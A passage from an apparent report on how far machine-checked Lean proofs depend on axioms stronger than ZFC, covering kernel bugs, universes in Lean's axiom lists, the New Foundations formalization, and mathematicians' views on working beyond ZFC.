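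Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction. In 2026 alone, developers repaired several bugs that let Lean's kernel accept invalid proofs. An engineer with limited time should therefore check the specification first, then run the proof through several up-to-date checkers, and worry about S last.

### How often the extra strength matters

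If ZFC is consistent, there are programs whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle but S can. One is the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, but it was designed to be such a program.

Proofs about ordinary programs mostly use induction on the number of steps or the size of the data, which PA already provides. Stronger principles are occasionally used. For example, computer scientists use Kruskal's tree theorem to prove that certain systems of rewrite rules always stop. Termination is a liveness property, so the axioms' consistency alone would not justify accepting such a proof, but Kruskal's theorem can be proved from much weaker axioms than ZFC.

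None of the machine-written proofs in this report is known to need more than ZFC. This is hard to check for Lean proofs, because Lean's lists of axioms leave out universes. So the list for Alpöge's proof does not show whether ZFC proves the Riemann hypothesis.

The example in the discussion that Hanson started was Sky Wilshaw's Lean formalization of Randall Holmes's proof that New Foundations is consistent. Holmes expected his argument to work in a theory weaker than ZFC, but counting the universes in the Lean proof cannot confirm this. Hanson added that no general method can remove the universes, because some theorems, such as Con(ZFC), need them. Con(ZFC) and Fermat's last theorem are both Π1 sentences, so a theorem's form does not show whether its Lean proof has a counterpart in ZFC.

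Few mathematicians seem to mind if a proof uses axioms stronger than ZFC. Timothy Chow thought that only a small number care about staying within ZFC, though he counted the Fields medallist Peter Scholze among them. Kevin Buzzard recalled that in the 1990s, number theorists knew how to rewrite part of Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem without mentioning categories, the general structures that raise these set-theoretic questions, but nobody did because it would have made the proof harder to read.
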